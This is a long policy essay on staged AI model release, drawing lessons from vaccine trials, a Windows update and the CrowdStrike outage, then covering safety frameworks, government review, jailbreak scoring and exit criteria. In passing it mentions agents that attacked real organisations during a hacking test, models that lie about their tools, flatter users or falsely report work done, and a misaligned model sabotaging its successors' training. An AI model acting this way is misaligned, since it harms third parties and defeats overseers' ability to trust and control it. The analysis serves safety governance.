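Testers clearly have better access and more relevant expertise. Customers often have more time, though they spend most of it on their own work. Their biggest advantage is realism. AISI's simulated company networks are smaller and simpler than real ones, so a model that can break into them may fail against a real company, or may find a way in that the simulation left out.

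Making tests more realistic can make them dangerous. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). It has since tightened the security of its tests.

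### Tasks no tester thought of

Customers' greatest advantage is that they don't start from a list of dangers to test for. In its work on catastrophic hacking, OpenAI concentrates on three scenarios, including a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. Those are sensible priorities, but a danger unlike any of them may go untested.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of the hacking challenges in one of OpenAI's internal sets, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model. OpenAI suspects that some of its biology tests have reached the same point. Customers, by contrast, keep bringing new problems. For example, a Glasswing bank used a model built for other work to help stop a fraudulent transfer.

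Experts can misjudge the tasks they do think of. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the beginners without AI and 27% of those with it would finish the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. The organisers had also expected cell culture to be hard for people with no training, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Test designers who can misjudge difficulty this badly will probably misjudge some of the dangers too.

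Customers are most useful as a source of ideas for new tests. If a customer lets its purchasing agents bargain with a supplier's agents, and no tester has tried anything similar, the developer's red team could copy the set-up with invented companies. It could then run 256 agents instead of four, remove the model's refusals, plant one agent that lies about its stock, and see how many others start lying.

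## The record of phased release in medicine and software

Vaccine makers and software companies released products in stages long before AI developers did. Some of their failures are documented well enough to trace who first saw a fault and what happened to their report.

### A rare side effect of a vaccine

In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The virus hospitalised about 50,000 young American children a year and killed about 20. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000 a year. Within a year of licensing, health officials suspected that the vaccine sometimes caused intussusception, a blockage that forms when one part of the bowel slides into the next.

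The trials had contained a hint of this risk. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel blockage, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups. The rate was 2.3 times as high among the vaccinated infants, but even if the vaccine had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would occur in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

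The trials could provide little feedback about intussusception because it rarely occurred. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* later put the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so trials of this size would be expected to produce only one or two extra cases in total. The five cases that did occur were also misleading, because all of them followed a second or third dose, whereas 13 of the first 15 cases reported after licensing followed the first.

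Officials still took the possible link seriously. The package insert listed the blockage as a possible side effect, and a government committee recommended watching for it. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes how staff also set up a search for it in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the national database for reports from doctors, manufacturers and families.

By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of bowel blockage in vaccinated infants. Eight of the infants had needed surgery and one had lost 18 centimetres of bowel, though all recovered. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 of them would have developed a blockage within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS contained only 11 such cases, so the reports, taken at face value, suggested that the vaccine was harmless.

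CDC knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so it also looked at studies based on hospital records. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years (one infant-year is one infant followed for a year), compared with 45 among infants who never received the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in that week was 292. Both studies had few cases, and the statistical range for the Kaiser comparison ran from a 30% lower risk to a risk 50 times higher.

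The CDC recommended postponing use of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, before there was proof that it caused harm. The pause itself did little harm because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October.

Most hidden faults are missed because no one recognizes them. This one was recognized because officials knew from the trials what to look for and could count cases from hospital records without relying on anyone to report them. An AI developer could do the same with little effort. If an agent deletes the wrong folder once during testing, the developer could name that failure in its notes to preview partners and search its logs for more cases, even if one deletion proves nothing.

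### A trial large enough to find it

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield failed. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), which comes largely from Merck, describes how the company redesigned its final trial around this one side effect.

Merck randomly assigned about 70,000 infants in 11 countries to the vaccine or a placebo. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, then every six weeks for up to a year after the first dose. They also gave parents a description of the symptoms. They completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

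Merck expected only about eight blockages in the relevant weeks, even with the planned minimum of 60,000 infants. A monitoring board compared the number of cases in the two groups throughout the trial and could recommend stopping if the difference crossed a boundary fixed in advance. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield crossed the boundary 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which CDC study supplied the risk estimate, while a harmless vaccine crossed it 6% of the time.

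The trial found a similar risk in both groups. Yet *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* cites post-release studies that found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants for both RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix. At that rate, the roughly 35,000 infants who got RotaTeq in the trial would have had fewer than one extra case on average. The remaining risk is about a tenth of RotaShield's, and the World Health Organization recommends both RotaTeq and Rotarix, so the larger trials did what they were meant to do. But ruling out a risk as large as RotaShield's took one of the largest vaccine trials ever run before licensing, even though the side effect was already known, and the trial still missed the smaller risk.

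### Side effects that nobody reports

After a drug's release, regulators depend partly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

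The feedback loop breaks somewhere between noticing a side effect and reporting it, and these studies can't show exactly where. A doctor may not connect a patient's rash with a new pill, or may make the connection but not have time to fill out the report form.

Even serious drug reactions mostly go unreported. In general practice, studies that counted serious reactions separately found that 80% of them went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

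Newer estimates for vaccines are better. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, divided the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate in patients' electronic health records. The table combines some of their results with older ones they cite.

| Event | Share reported to VAERS |
|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% |
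| Severe allergic reaction after seasonal flu vaccine | 13% |
| Severe allergic reaction after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | 25% |
| Bowel blockage after RotaShield | 47% |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% |
| Severe allergic reaction after the 2009 swine flu vaccine | 76% |

Severe events are clearly more likely to be reported, but asking people to report also raises the rate. Health agencies had promoted reporting heavily during the swine flu pandemic, which may explain the 76% figure. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the same vaccine, VAERS received about 55% of the expected cases among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same age. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy explains the difference. These two figures rest on five and eight cases, so the true gap could be much smaller.

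Knowledge of under-reporting for drugs in general has hardly changed since 2006. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still describes its extent as unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported. The number of reports in the European database has grown, but the increase seems to come mainly from non-serious reactions reported by patients and other non-professionals.

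Preview partners may report a larger share of problems than doctors do, because they have a contact at the developer and fewer products to keep track of. But if they reported only 6% of failures, the rule-of-three limit for the hypothetical preview would rise from 4.3 to 71 failures per million sessions.

Medicine also has a way to estimate the reporting rate. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) arrived at the 47% in the table by matching VAERS reports with the cases in two separate studies and using the overlap to estimate how many cases VAERS had missed. An AI developer could do the same with its customers' reports and the cases its automated monitor finds. Suppose the monitor finds 100 wrongly deleted folders, customers report 60, and 30 are on both lists. So customers reported 30% of the folders the monitor found. If they reported the same share of all wrongly deleted folders,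 there were about 200, and about 70 of them are on neither list.

This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a dramatic deletion is likely to appear on both lists and one that few people notice is likely to appear on neither. However, the estimate uses data that a developer with a monitor already has.

### Lost files in Windows

In early October 2018, Microsoft offered Windows 10 version 1809 to people who clicked "check for updates". It stopped the release two days later because some of them had lost files. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) put the reported losses at 0.01% of installations.

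The fault came from a fix for a problem that customers had reported. Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive. After the previous update, some people who had done this complained that they now had an extra, empty copy of the folder. Microsoft wrote code to remove the duplicates, but some people had changed the folder's location without moving their files, and the new version deleted those files along with the old folder. Microsoft offered free help but couldn't guarantee that any files would be recovered.

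Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem* (2018) found that testers had warned Microsoft about deleted documents, in reports up to three months old. The testers were members of the Windows Insider programme, volunteers who run unfinished versions of Windows. Their reports had between 3 and 10 votes from other users and sat among thousands of requests, such as one for a more modern-looking file browser. Thurrott concluded that Microsoft had probably never noticed them.

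Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018), citing unnamed sources, says instead that engineers did see the reports but mistook them for a harmless problem they already knew about. Updates sometimes logged people into a temporary account with an empty Documents folder. For two years, a few testers a month had therefore reported missing files that were still safe in their normal accounts. Microsoft had added a message to explain this.

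The second account is more specific and explains why engineers could read a report of vanished files without being alarmed. In either case, the testers noticed the loss, knew it was a failure and reported it. The feedback process failed at the fifth step, when nobody at Microsoft reproduced the fault on a computer with a moved folder.

Microsoft responded by letting testers rate a problem's severity from one to ten. This should help with serious reports that get few votes, although Windows Central expected many testers to exaggerate. It would have helped less with a mistaken diagnosis, because a tester in a temporary account also believed that every file was gone and would have given the problem a ten.

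The company's usual measures of quality did not help either. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018), published when the company re-released the update in November, reported that customer support calls had been falling for three years and that the previous version had the best user ratings of any Windows 10 release. A fault that affects one installation in 10,000 barely changes such averages. Microsoft acknowledged that it was still looking for better ways to detect high-impact problems that produce few reports and weak signals.

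AI developers can easily make the same mistake, because they also have familiar, harmless explanations for complaints. When a partner reports that an agent has deleted its customer records, a support team that has seen ten similar complaints may assume that this agent, like the others, was only looking in the wrong folder.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small configuration file that crashed computers, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

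By then the file had affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, 2024). The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list, and cost those companies $5.4 billion (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion (Society of Actuaries, *CrowdStrike Disruption*). The $5.4 billion estimate covers only lost revenue and extra costs at very large companies and leaves out Microsoft, so the total damage must have been greater.

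The feedback loop worked almost perfectly. The crashes were obvious failures, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little over an hour. But it had sent the file to everyone at once, so the harm was done by then, and the withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received it. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of computers online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new part of the software could be told to check 21 pieces of information but received only 20. The 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, in all 12 automated test cases and in four files that CrowdStrike released in March and April, so the software never tried to read the missing item. The file released on 19 July was the first to require a specific value in that field.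 When the software tried to check it, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike relied partly on those four successful releases when it decided to send out the next one, but they provided no evidence about this fault. More releases like them would not have provided any either.

The company already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But these precautions did not cover the configuration files, which were meant to counter new attacks quickly. A customer on an older version could therefore receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

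CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, waiting between groups to collect data on crashes and other problems. It also lets customers decide when to accept the files. If the first group had been 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, releasing files in stages delays protection against new attacks for everyone outside the first group.

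AI developers also make quick changes outside their staged releases. They adjust a model's system prompt or classifiers after launch, sometimes within hours, as OpenAI did when it tried to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. A developer that previews a model for weeks and then changes its system prompt for every user at once is doing roughly what CrowdStrike did before the outage.

### What releasing in stages does well

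These cases strongly support staged release for faults that are fairly common and quick to appear. Microsoft's fault was much rarer than CrowdStrike's, but it still showed up within two days, while only the most eager users had the update. If all of the more than 700 million Windows 10 devices had installed the update and lost files at the reported rate, about 70,000 people would have been affected, and probably more, since not everyone reports a loss.

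The same reasoning applies to AI. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in roughly one answer in 500. At that rate, the hypothetical preview would expose its users to about 1,400 such lies in two weeks, while a full release would expose the public to about 200,000 a day. Even if the developer learned nothing new from the preview, far fewer people would encounter the fault before someone fixed it.

Staged release can also help people who aren't using the product. The Glasswing partners patched their own software before models with similar skills reached the public. In this respect a preview can do more than a medical trial, because early doses of a vaccine don't make it safer for the next child.

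### What clinical trials have that previews lack

Most AI previews lack the features that let Merck's trial detect a rare harm, though a preview may look like a clinical trial, in which a few people try a new product under supervision before everyone gets it.

Merck's vaccine trial had a control group. Half the infants got a placebo, so the researchers knew how many bowel blockages to expect without the vaccine. If agents at a bank delete ten folders by mistake in a month, the developer doesn't know how many the bank's staff would have deleted. It could find out by randomly assigning half the tasks to an older model or to people. Developers already run randomised comparisons, but they have to measure the right outcome, and OpenAI didn't do so with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

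Merck could also define precisely what it was counting. A blocked bowel shows up on a scan, and researchers knew roughly how soon after a dose it would occur. A deleted folder is about as easy to define. Helping an attacker is much harder to define, since the same answer may help a defender, and the attack may come months later or never.

Follow-up would be the easiest feature to copy. Merck's staff called parents on fixed days and asked about a particular illness, rather than waiting for worried parents to call. A developer with 50 partners could call each one every week and ask whether an agent had deleted anything, widened its own permissions or reported work it hadn't done. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 partners an account representative they could send feedback to, which is closer to the reporting systems that miss most side effects.

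Trials also have rules about who may be put at risk. A parent can refuse to enrol a child in a vaccine trial, and a child who is enrolled may benefit from the vaccine. A company in a preview agrees to the risk for itself, but its customers may not know that an agent is handling their records. The volunteers who maintained open-source software never agreed to receive hundreds of reports from Anthropic's model. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on patients who get no benefit from it.

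Finally, a vaccine maker can't decide alone that its product is safe. Wyeth needed a licence for RotaShield and had to pay for the Kaiser study to get it. Manufacturers must also report every adverse event they hear about, a kind of duty that AI laws are only beginning to impose. The US government had some control over the GPT-5.6 preview, since it approved the customers and tested the model. But neither the government nor OpenAI published a limit on failures that would have stopped the release, as Merck's boundaries would have stopped its trial.

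Previews can gather data faster than clinical trials. Merck needed four years to enrol and follow its infants, whereas the 50 customers in the hypothetical preview would produce 70,000 sessions in a day and a half. This speed matters because a model may be out of date in four months. A developer could run a trial like Merck's within weeks to look for deleted folders, if it accounted for the similarity between sessions from the same customer, but it would miss harms that take months to appear.

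### When withdrawing the product isn't enough

Some of the harm in these cases was permanent. Surgeons couldn't replace the infant's lost bowel, and Microsoft couldn't guarantee that any user's files would be recovered. But new harm largely stopped once the companies withdrew their products. CDC found no increased risk more than three weeks after a dose, so the risk from the vaccine ended within a month of the last vaccination.

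This is also true of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. But if thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can't switch off the copy or fix its faults. The thieves can also remove the copy's safeguards by training it further.

Knowledge is just as hard to take back. If a model finds a new way to break into a common kind of server and somebody publishes the method, the servers stay open to attack until their owners patch them, even if the model is withdrawn. A preview limits this danger only while its members keep both the model and its discoveries to themselves.

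Attackers create a further difficulty because they respond to what the developer does. Nobody was trying to cause bowel blockages after vaccination, and the rates in the following week were nearly the same in Minnesota and California, though the numbers were small. Merck could use the measured risk of RotaShield to calculate how likely its own trial was to detect a similar risk. A developer can't make the same calculation for jailbreaks from their success rate during a preview. A new classifier may block a known technique, such as Amazon's, almost every time, but an attacker whose request is blocked will try a different one.

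## Deciding when to widen access

Merck decided in advance what result would stop its vaccine trial. An AI developer can likewise set exit criteria in advance, which are conditions a model must meet before it moves to the next stage of release. One criterion might be that an agent wrongly deletes a folder in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. Other industries usually work in this order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, and later compares the evidence with that standard.

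The leading AI developers have published rules for releasing models, but few of the rules are this exact. The US government has its own secret threshold.

### What the developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, this group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

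OpenAI's capability thresholds are clearer than its promise to minimise risks "sufficiently". It placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical for hacking because, in tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. Another laboratory could repeat that test, but could not test whether OpenAI had kept its promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, calls the required level of assurance very unclear. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public although British testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, so finding some is evidently not enough to stop a release.

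Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They approve a Risk Report, in which the company weighs its models' remaining dangers against their benefits. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

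Anthropic must get an outside review of the report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The trust can also ask for a review.

In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to bring its own models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now recommends its strictest standards to the whole industry but says it can't commit to meeting them alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but under the new policy the strictest conditions are not exit criteria for Anthropic's own models.

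Anthropic can also change the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between February and May, and a fifth followed in July. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as letting the trust request outside reviews. Others made the policy easier for Anthropic to follow. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It said the extension would prevent rushed testing, which may well be true, but a deadline that a company can extend after missing it is weaker than the one Merck had.

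*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they didn't already know about.

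Unfortunately, the policies barely address finding unknown dangers, which is where early customers could help most. The scores also have limits. They cover written promises rather than what the companies do, they predate Anthropic's rewrite, and the researchers based their criteria on a framework that some of them had helped write.

### The secret threshold

The US government's role rests mainly on the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners".

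The 30 days therefore come before a preview, so officials can learn what the model does from their own tests but won't have any customer reports. Officials also help choose the partners. Under the order, partners get early access to promote secure innovation and better protect critical infrastructure. Those are good reasons to include a power company, but partners chosen for those reasons won't necessarily be good at finding a model's faults.

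The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus, or that often deleted files without permission, might stay below the threshold and skip the process.

The order rules out any mandatory licence. Mondaq reports that the 30-day period replaced a planned 90 days. It adds, however, that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, so developers know that officials have other powers.

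Officials finished the detailed rules in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to them, but that the administration had no plans to publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found them still unpublished in September. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the rules should include which trusted partners get early access. There is a case for hiding the test, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it. The case for hiding the rules about partners is much weaker, and without them outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or the 30 days ran out.

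Anthropic made further promises on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. Before the broad release of any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, and have its technical staff work alongside them. It will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing. It also promised computing power for government research. These promises are useful, especially the access to safeguards, which the Glasswing partners had little reason to test. But Anthropic didn't promise to wait for the officials' approval, and it didn't specify how early it would give access or how quickly it would investigate jailbreaks.

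### Reports after something has gone wrong

State laws deal mostly with what happens after a failure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

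SB 53 also makes it somewhat riskier for developers to break published promises. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage developers to write vague promises, because those are hard to violate.

Both deadlines are much shorter than the roughly three months the Australian government waited to learn of the Medicare breach. But the reports go to state officials in California and New York, who may not know who the victims are or how to reach them. The laws also cover only critical incidents, so they would not require a report about an agent that deletes one firm's folder, even if it has done the same at 500 other firms.

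### Scoring a jailbreak

A developer that hears of a jailbreak during a preview has to decide whether to fix it next month, fix it tonight or take the model offline. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June with no shared scale to refer to. The scale that Anthropic has since been drafting with other companies scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do;
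- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little human effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital reports a jailbreak. After about 40 attempts, the engineer got a model to write a working attack on one brand of infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The engineer had to repair the code by hand and has told nobody else. The table compares this report with a second hypothetical case, a prompt posted on a public forum that makes the model write simple network scans. Scores run from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and are also hypothetical, since Anthropic's June proposal has no formula.

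| Criterion | Attack on the pump | Network scans |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3: weaker models all fail | 1: weaker models do it too |
| Breadth | 1: one brand of pump | 2: several kinds of scan |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: 40 attempts and an expert | 3: works on the first try |
| Discoverability | 1: only the engineer knows | 3: anyone can read it |
| Sum | 6 | 9 |

A developer that added the scores would deal with the harmless prompt first, and multiplying them would make the ranking even worse (3 against 18). The developer would do better to consider capability gain first, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can wait, however famous it is. This also explains how the two sides in June could be arguing about different things. "Fix this code" was about as easy to use as a jailbreak can be, while Anthropic's tests suggested the capability gain was small.

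The four criteria also leave out how much harm an attack would do. A narrow jailbreak gets a low score for breadth even if its one target is a pump that keeps patients alive. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, but its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic should respond as quickly to a jailbreak that threatens the pump, before anyone uses it in an attack.

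Scores can also change quickly. If a colleague of the engineer posts the prompt online, discoverability immediately rises from 1 to 3, and strangers will soon work out how to get the same result in fewer than 40 attempts. A developer should therefore rescore a report whenever it learns something new, and probably assume from the start that the prompt will become public.

### The case for releasing models broadly

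OpenAI believes in broad access, reached in steps. The public will quickly run into faults that 50 partners never would. Broad access also helps people who defend computer systems. OpenAI objected to government-approved access as a long-term default because that arrangement keeps the best tools from those defenders, as well as from ordinary users, companies and partners abroad.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though mostly critical of the company, offers another argument. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, people will probably misuse it on a small scale before anyone misuses it on a large scale, so the developer can notice the small cases and withdraw the model.

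The best reply is that the public includes attackers, who also learn from the release. Defenders need time to install patches, as the open-source maintainers did in the spring, and a single unpatched flaw is enough for an attacker. The argument about small-scale misuse also assumes that somebody notices the small cases and that the worst attacker doesn't come first. Those assumptions seem reasonable for fraud, which many people attempt, but much less so for a biological weapon, which a single careful group might attempt once.

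OpenAI reserves some hacking abilities for vetted users and doesn't defend unlimited access. When it announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it also conceded that thresholds based on benchmarks can't capture every way people may use a model. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how long the restricted stage should last.

### The case for waiting

Anthropic has become more cautious since the summer. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

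Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If safeguards are improving, a strong model will be safer to release in six months than it is today. Meanwhile, vetted users can do a lot of good with it, as the Glasswing partners did.

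Releasing a model too early could also do much more harm than waiting too long. Somebody might use it to shut down a hospital, whereas an unnecessary wait would leave people with a slightly worse model for a few months.

However, vetted users are often the defenders who need the least help. Apple and JPMorganChase already have large security teams, while a rural hospital may have one person who also does general IT support. The executive order asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. If that happens, it would answer much of this objection. Otherwise, small organisations will still be exposed when attackers get a comparable model from another developer.

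The promise to wait "until safeguards improve" also needs a numerical threshold. Without one, Anthropic could end the pause when it needs the revenue or continue it for years, and outsiders couldn't say it had broken the promise in either case.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that good work can make the risks very small, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

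### The case for not releasing some models at all

Some people inside the companies agree with Mowshowitz. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think this is fixable, while others think training should stop.

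A staged release assumes that the developer can control the model at the first stage. If the developer's own engineers can't keep a model inside a test environment, a bank's engineers have even less chance, because they know less about the model and have fewer ways to stop it. More feedback won't help, since the first serious report might describe harm that nobody can reverse. On this view, releasing such a model to a few customers would itself be an accident, though a smaller one than a wide release.

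Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In its policy, Anthropic says it expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned model to be greatest inside AI companies, where the model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge its safety. Thieves can also steal an internal model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its models' weights, which it presumably did not think was good enough.

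This answer works as a reply to staff who want to keep the strongest models for internal use only, but not to those who want training to stop. If anything, it supports stopping, because the company might be wiser not to build a model that is dangerous even when nobody outside can use it.

Amodei replies to them that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that developers can build it safely. The first reason is the strongest, but it counts mainly against one company or country stopping alone, and less against an agreement that others could verify. Amodei does want the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety.

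The best choice depends on the kind of fault. For ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers and needless refusals, OpenAI is right that developers learn the most from broad release and that the risk is acceptable. A model that is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview should go to vetted users first, because misuse would do far more harm than a few months' delay. A developer that can't control a model in its own tests should not give it to customers, however well chosen, and should stop using it internally for anything important.

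### A plan in three stages

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer wants to release an agent that works with files, email and code. The agent runs only on the developer's computers, and the developer can control it in internal tests. Each organisation runs 500 sessions a day.

| Stage | Users | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1: four weeks | 60 organisations | Wrongful deletions below 1 in 5,000 sessions; outside experts need at least 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak |
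| 2: eight weeks | 2,000 organisations | Wrongful deletions below 1 in 100,000 sessions; at least 200 hours for a jailbreak |
| 3: general release | Anyone who accepts the terms | None, but the developer suspends the agent if either measure falls back below the standard for stage 2 |

The developer publishes these exit criteria before the first customer starts and publicly explains any later change. This should stop it from using early users' satisfaction to justify a release, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 would probably have failed at stage 1, since the British testers often needed only hours. They had inside information, so the criterion also has to specify how much the testers know. If there isn't enough evidence after four weeks, the agent stays at its current stage. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly recommends giving the narrowest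 access by default to a system that hasn't yet demonstrated its safety.

Criteria can only cover failures that somebody thought of. The developer could also require itself to explain every serious incident that wasn't on its list before widening access, but it would still miss incidents that nobody notices. Even an agent just inside the limit of 1 in 100,000 would wrongly delete nearly 1,000 folders a day if it ran 100 million sessions a day. The developer has to decide in advance whether it can defend that many deletions, which is much of the reason to write the limit down.

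The developer picks the 60 organisations for variety, because similar customers would keep producing similar sessions. They include a rural clinic, a school, a small accounting firm, a company that works in Vietnamese and several with very old computers, as well as the usual banks and software companies. Suppose the correlation between one customer's sessions (ρ) is 0.001, the developer hears about half of all wrongful deletions, and it hears of none in four weeks. The upper limit on the rate of wrongful deletions is then about 1 in 9,300 sessions. Doubling the stage to eight weeks lowers the limit only to 1 in 9,700, whereas doubling the number of organisations lowers it to 1 in 18,700.

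Even so, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 60 uses a storage system found in 1% of organisations. With 2,000 organisations at stage 2, that chance is close to zero, provided that the developer doesn't select against old systems. A more varied group of honest customers still won't include attackers, so under the plan the developer also pays outside experts to look for jailbreaks.

To join, an organisation must keep logs that the developer's software can search for failures. The logs may stay in the customer's storage, but the customer's staff must read a sample of the flagged sessions and share the details of real failures. These rules are meant to catch hidden failures, such as an agent that says it ran tests when it didn't. Some hospitals and banks will refuse, and the logs won't show harm that comes months later.

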